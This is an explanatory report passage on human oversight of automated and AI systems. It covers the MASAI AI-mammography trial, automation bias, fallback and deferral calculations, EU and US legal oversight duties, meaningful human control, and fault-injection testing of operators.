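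*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), published in *The Lancet* in January, gives the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table combines the paper's figures with group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and detection rates from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

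| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading work fell by 44% with AI. The trial tested whether the rate of interval cancers with AI would be no more than 20% higher than without it. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, and the 95% confidence interval, 0.65 to 1.18, stayed just below the limit of 1.20. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, describes it as non-significant, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases".

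The increase in sensitivity has stronger statistical support but is harder to interpret. Screening with AI found roughly 75 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel interprets the increase more favourably, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive but had not spread to the lymph nodes.

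MASAI is strong evidence for this particular arrangement, because it randomised patients and followed them for two years. It is weaker evidence for letting a machine decide alone, since at least one radiologist read every examination. The trial also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the examinations and how much from marking suspicious areas. Non-randomised studies in Denmark and Germany also found more cancers with AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against averaging MASAI's results with those of two other prospective studies, because the three were designed to answer different questions.

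### Does the machine have to be much better than people?

Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that, with some exceptions, nobody should use an algorithmic tool for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than people at the task. They cite evidence that people stop checking a system that is usually right, and argue that neither experience nor training reliably prevents this. They conclude that a fairly reliable machine is the most dangerous kind, but that once a machine is good enough, it no longer matters much whether anyone checks it.

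If no machine can make the whole decision almost perfectly, the paper recommends automating only the parts that a machine does almost perfectly and leaving people with real work on the rest. It praises a plan by New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which handles about two million injury claims a year. The software could approve simple claims but not decline any, and it passed the rest to staff. A software error might cost the corporation money, but could not deprive an injured person of support. The paper also cautiously accepts tools so unreliable that people would stay alert when using them.

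The argument is strongest where a person only monitors, as in partly automated driving. Even there, a machine that is slightly better than people could be enough. If a person follows the machine blindly, the errors are the machine's, so a machine that errs on 5% of cases improves on a person who errs on 6%, provided its errors are no more serious. A wider margin is sensible mainly because error rates are uncertain. A machine that makes no mistakes in 300 test cases could still have a true error rate of about 1%.

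The requirement looks too strict when people and machines share the work. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations of a person and an AI outperformed either alone when the person was the better of the two. Mammography software also doesn't clearly meet the requirement. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). Yet comparable software did well in MASAI when combined with radiologists.

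The exception for unreliable tools is also risky. The students in Skitka's study underestimated their aid but still followed most of its wrong instructions. It would be better to compare the whole arrangement, including the people in it, with the one it would replace. The MASAI trial made this comparison, which is more useful to a screening programme than knowing whether the software beats a radiologist.

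### When nobody answers in time

Every arrangement that relies on a person needs a plan for when that person doesn't respond. A safe fallback state is one the machine can enter by itself and remain in, without serious harm, until someone takes over. The deferral rule can include it. Let q be the probability that the person answers in time, and F the expected loss if the machine has to use the fallback. Deferral then pays if:

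q·H + (1 − q)·F + c < M

Suppose the reviewer with the full file answers in time in 90% of cases. If the fallback loses 8 points per 100 cases, the total loss from deferring is 5.4 + 0.8 + 2 = 8.2, which is still lower than the machine's 10. If the fallback loses 50, the total is 12.4, and letting the machine decide is better. An accurate reviewer who is sometimes absent is therefore useful only if waiting is reasonably safe.

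EDPS recommends that systems halt or change what they are doing in conditions they are not equipped for, and make this clear to users. Halting is often right for a benefits claim or a command on a computer. It can be wrong for an infusion pump, because the patient may depend on the drug. It may be safer for the pump to continue at the last approved dose and call a nurse. A car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle, and an aircraft can't stop at all. A fallback that is safe for one machine can be dangerous when hundreds use it at once, as the robotaxis did in San Francisco.

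The machine has to start the fallback while there is still time to complete it. Suppose a car is 15 seconds away from roadworks it can't handle and needs 8 seconds to pull over safely. It can wait at most 7 seconds for the driver. Some average response times in the takeover studies were longer than that, so some drivers would not yet have taken over when the car had to begin pulling over.

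## Legal duties of human oversight and how to test whether it works

Organisations can't always choose freely among these arrangements, because some laws require a person to oversee a machine or take part in its decisions. Two of the four rules in the table are European and two are American.

| Rule | The person | The system | The organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Understands the system's limits and can overrule or stop it | Allows effective oversight and can halt safely | Assigns trained people who have authority and support |
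| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Has the power to change the decision | No specific design rule | Does not leave important decisions solely to a machine, with some exceptions |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Uses appropriate judgement over the use of force | Shows its status and keeps to limits of time and place | Trains operators, and has senior officials review some weapons |
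| US cockpit rule 14 CFR 25.1302 | Is qualified and trained | Behaves predictably and gives the crew the information they need | Shows the regulator that the design complies |

### Europe's rules

The EU AI Act of 2024 places duties on organisations that build or use "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Article 14 requires the company that builds such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

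The Act also calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, although Skitka found that teaching students about it did not reduce their omission errors. Neither article specifies how many of a system's errors an overseer must catch.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). There is therefore no record yet of how regulators enforce Article 14.

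Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions, such as explicit consent, come with safeguards that usually include a right to human review.

An organisation could try to avoid the rule by having someone sign off every decision. In 2017 guidance quoted in *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems*, European data protection regulators said that oversight must be more than a "token gesture". They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the available data.

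In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union addressed another way around Article 22. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, for how likely that person was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Having a person make the final decision therefore does not remove the protection if the score largely determines the outcome. How much reliance counts as strong is still open to argument.

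It can also be hard to say which decision a machine has made. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* describes an English local authority whose software read social workers' case notes and predicted which older people were at risk of falling. Call-centre staff phoned the people it picked out and chose a service for each, such as an exercise class. Project team members often reminded one another that a person always decided what care someone received, but the software had largely determined who got a call.

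Under one proposal, a practitioner would have reviewed the software's list, but nobody would have checked the people it missed. If the authority had 10,000 people in its records and the software picked out 500, reviewing the list at five minutes a person would take about 42 hours, while reviewing everyone would take more than 800 hours.

### US rules for weapons and cockpits

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every target, and the Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

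The directive is more specific about equipment. The interface must make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also requires a fallback for when a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its operators intended. The weapon must then end the attack or request further instructions.

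The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts some defensive systems that an operator supervises, including those that protect bases and crewed ships from sudden or massed attacks. The exemption seems to cover the Patriot, but the rules on interfaces, training and testing would still apply.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets may fall outside it, even if it influences a strike more than the missile's guidance does. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating a kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also addresses the lack of agreement on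 what counts as an autonomous weapon.

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update; Military Times still cited the 2023 text in its report of a September hearing. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can monitor and correct, and it keeps commanders and heads of agencies accountable. The Senate Armed Services Committee has separately backed a bill that would write the human-judgement requirement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

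Military doctrine may be moving in a different direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says that targeting principles revised in April 2026 envisage a shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true if the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing current practice. But the change would matter a great deal, because instead of approving actions, people might only be able to veto them.

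The cockpit rule, 14 CFR 25.1302, dates from 2013 and matches the human factors research most closely. A manufacturer must show that trained crews can safely perform all the tasks associated with the equipment. The equipment must give crews the information they need, clearly and in time to use it, and show the effects of their actions where safety depends on knowing those effects. Its behaviour must be predictable and unambiguous, and must allow the crew to intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help the crew manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make.

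An autopilot that responds to the same altitude selection in two ways, depending on a value it never displays, would be hard to defend under this rule. A regulator can also check for such a flaw before the aircraft flies, but can't easily check whether a commander's judgement was appropriate.

### What makes control meaningful

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the facts that bear on them. The second, "tracing", requires that people can trace the system's actions to at least one person who designs or uses it, understands what it can do, and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

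Some pumps give patients a painkiller on request. The drug can slow breathing, which is a reason to stop giving it. A pump that responds only to the patient's requests does not track that reason, but one that also measures breathing can. An engineer may know that the pump has no breathing sensor but not know that the ward leaves patients unattended, while the nurse knows the ward's routine but assumes there is a sensor. Tracing then fails because nobody understands both the machine and how the ward uses it.

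Pressing an approval button does not by itself satisfy either condition. A railway barrier that lowers for every train could meet both without anyone watching it. The account's main strength is its focus on what the system responds to and who understands it.

The two conditions are harder to use as a legal test. The reasons of a commander, a lawyer and a civilian can conflict, and the conditions don't settle whose reasons the system should follow. A designer far from the scene could also satisfy the tracing condition without being able to stop the machine. An engineer still has to turn the conditions into something measurable.

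### Do the rules ask for something people can't do?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies and found that they rely on forms of oversight that, the evidence suggests, people mostly can't provide. Such policies can do harm if a government adopts a flawed algorithm because of the promised oversight and then blames the overseer when the algorithm fails. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, with public review before adoption.

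Poland's public employment service is an example of human oversight that existed mostly on paper. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support, and advisers had the authority to change its classifications. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, the advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to overrule the algorithm. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

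EDPS also cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the tool's recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure doesn't show how often the police caught a wrong recommendation, and the 97% rate at which programmers approve permission prompts has the same limitation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person who takes the blame a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

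In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the NTSB found that the car's software had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact without ever recognising her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had not done enough to ensure its safety drivers watched the road. The driver's inattention contributed to the death, but Elish's point still applies because the criminal penalty fell on the person with the least influence over the car's design.

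In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop". In a robot's control loop, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the motors. A person who joins that loop can see the effect of each instruction and correct it. A system that helps decide on loans has no such loop, because the decision doesn't normally go back to the sources of the data. The phrase can therefore make a product sound safe without revealing what the person sees or can change.

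The criticism of the phrase is sound, but it doesn't show that the person has no effect. Wilson and colleagues suggest more useful questions, including what the people involved can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening changes anything.

### Conditions for effective oversight

EDPS accepts much of this criticism but still treats human oversight as one safeguard among several. Its 2025 report takes four necessary conditions from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues:

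- The system gives operators a means to intervene and overrule it.
- Operators have the information they need to evaluate its decisions.
- They have agency, meaning that they are really able to overrule it when appropriate.
- Their intentions fit the role, so that they try to prevent harm and unfair treatment.

The Polish advisers lacked the third condition. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, illustrates the fourth. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management set targets that rewarded volume, and many staff processed notices without proper review.

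An experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, also cited by EDPS, suggests that the problem extends beyond badly run agencies. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

Operators can't meet these conditions by themselves. The EDPS asks organisations to give operators enough time, train them on examples of the system's failures, and let them overrule it without fear of punishment. After an accident, investigators should ask what the operator did, and also why the system produced so many alerts or why the procedures were inadequate. The EDPS does not offer this as a legal interpretation. The four conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since an operator who meets them all can still miss a fault.

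There are also reasons besides catching errors to keep a person involved in automated decisions. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Crootof and two colleagues, lists several roles for people, including justifying a decision, protecting the dignity of those it affects and being accountable for it. If software stops someone's benefits, they may want an official who can listen, give reasons and answer for the result, even if the official makes no fewer errors.

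The responsible person can be someone other than the one at the screen. A hospital director who buys risk-scoring software, or an official who approves a weapon, has weeks to read the test results and the power to refuse it, while a nurse or gunner may have seconds and no such power. Giving the senior person the main responsibility would answer much of Elish's objection, but only if courts and investigators hold that person to account.

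### The September 2026 hearing

Witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress, that military AI may leave people formally responsible for decisions they can't properly examine. Military Times reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said. She also said AI had shortened some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

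The commission opened the hearing with a case from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic on one man's face and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Few targeting systems would record the expression Ellison acted on, so the case is a good argument for human judgement when there is time to use it. A single case can't show how often soldiers in his position judge correctly.

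Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said AI can also help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery, and warned against blaming it for every problem. He asked how far the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon state in its annual reports on civilian casualties whether AI was involved.

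The testimony is expert opinion and doesn't measure how often human approval is only a formality. Measuring that would require the data Feldstein and Klasing asked for, and some of the capacity to collect it has been lost. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department's programme to reduce civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data platform.

### Analysing each handover of information

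An organisation can look for weak points before anyone uses a system. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a hazard analysis of every point at which a person and a machine exchange information. The analyst draws their activities side by side and marks each exchange, then asks the same questions about each one. For information going from the machine to the person, these include:

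- How often is the output acceptable, and do the unacceptable ones follow a pattern?
- Does the same input always give the same output?
- Can a small change in the input change the output a lot?
- Does the machine report how uncertain it is?
- Does it cope with conditions at the edge of those it was designed for?
- Will people use the output as the designer intended?

The example is an invented air traffic control system in which AI recommends changes to the runway schedule. It draws on a real incident in December 2023, when an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a busy controller missed a chance to land it earlier. In the example, an aircraft requests an unplanned landing. The controller and the software each work out a place for it in the landing sequence, and the controller chooses between the two plans.

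One possible failure is that the controller can't understand the recommendation in time. Larwood and colleagues identify two possible causes. The data may be at the edge of what the software can handle, or the recommended sequence may keep changing in response to small changes in the input. They also identify two opposite results, in which the controller learns to ignore the software or follows it without understanding it.

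The software could propose a new sequence only when it would save at least, say, three minutes, so that the recommendation changes less often. It could also warn the controller when conditions approach its limits, although it may not detect them reliably. Supervisors could watch for controllers who accept almost all or almost none of the software's recommendations.

Larwood and colleagues did not try the method with controllers, and it doesn't estimate how likely each failure is. It is useful because it makes someone examine exchanges that each team might assume another has covered. Such a diagram of the targeting process behind the Minab strike could have exposed the missing link between the analyst's note and the target database.

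### Inserting known faults

Hazard analysis identifies faults worth testing. To find out whether operators catch them, an organisation can insert them into realistic work and measure what happens. A useful test has several parts:

1. Choose faults from the hazard analysis, including outdated records, missing facts and silent alarms as well as wrong advice.
2. Mix them with normal cases, and don't tell operators when to expect one.
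3. Give operators their real displays, staffing, time limits and other tasks.
4. Reproduce all the alerts and misleading readings that each fault would cause.
5. Record how many faults they detect, how long they take to reach a correct decision, and how often they wrongly overrule correct output.

Boeing's tests of the 737 MAX lacked the fourth part. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that regulators require manufacturers to consider every alert and indication that could affect how pilots respond. Mysyshyn called for similar military tests, with realistic time pressure and a check that operators can interrupt the system.

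The invented results below are for 1,000 cases, of which 50 contain a fault.

| Measure | Quiet room, no other tasks | Real displays and workload |
|---|---|---|
| Faults detected | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Correct decision before the deadline | 43 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overruled | 10 of 950 | 19 of 950 |

A company that tested its operators only in a quiet room could claim that they detect 90% of faults, even though they correct only 40% in time at work. An average response time could hide this problem if it left out operators who never responded, so the company should report the share of operators who decide correctly before the deadline.

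Wrongful overrides matter because real faults are usually much rarer than faults inserted for a test. If one case in 500 has a fault in service, 100,000 cases will contain 200 faults. Operators who perform as they did under real workload would correct 80 of them, but would also overrule about 2,000 correct outputs, or 25 for every fault they correct. Stopping one wrongful strike by a weapon could easily justify 25 delays, but correcting one faulty credit check might not justify 25 wrongful overrides.

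Operators may also do worse in service than in the test, because people miss more problems when problems are rare. Small tests give imprecise estimates. If operators correct 20 of 50 faults, the true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 55%, even if the faults are independent.

Threat Image Projection already tests security screeners during their daily work. It inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals, then tells screeners whether they caught or missed each one. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends it to keep operators alert. But the fictional threats also make threats seem more common, so the results may overstate how well screeners would perform without the test.

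Inserting faults into live work is acceptable only if someone can remove them before they do harm. A hospital could add old scans with known results to a radiologist's list, but an airline should use a simulator. An organisation should repeat the test after a major software update.

Testing with known faults can't reveal every weakness, because someone has to think of the faults first. Organisations can also have people review a sample of real decisions, which may expose errors nobody anticipated. The EDPS advises making the sample representative of the people affected and reviewing more cases when the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. However, a reviewer may find an error only after the decision has taken effect.
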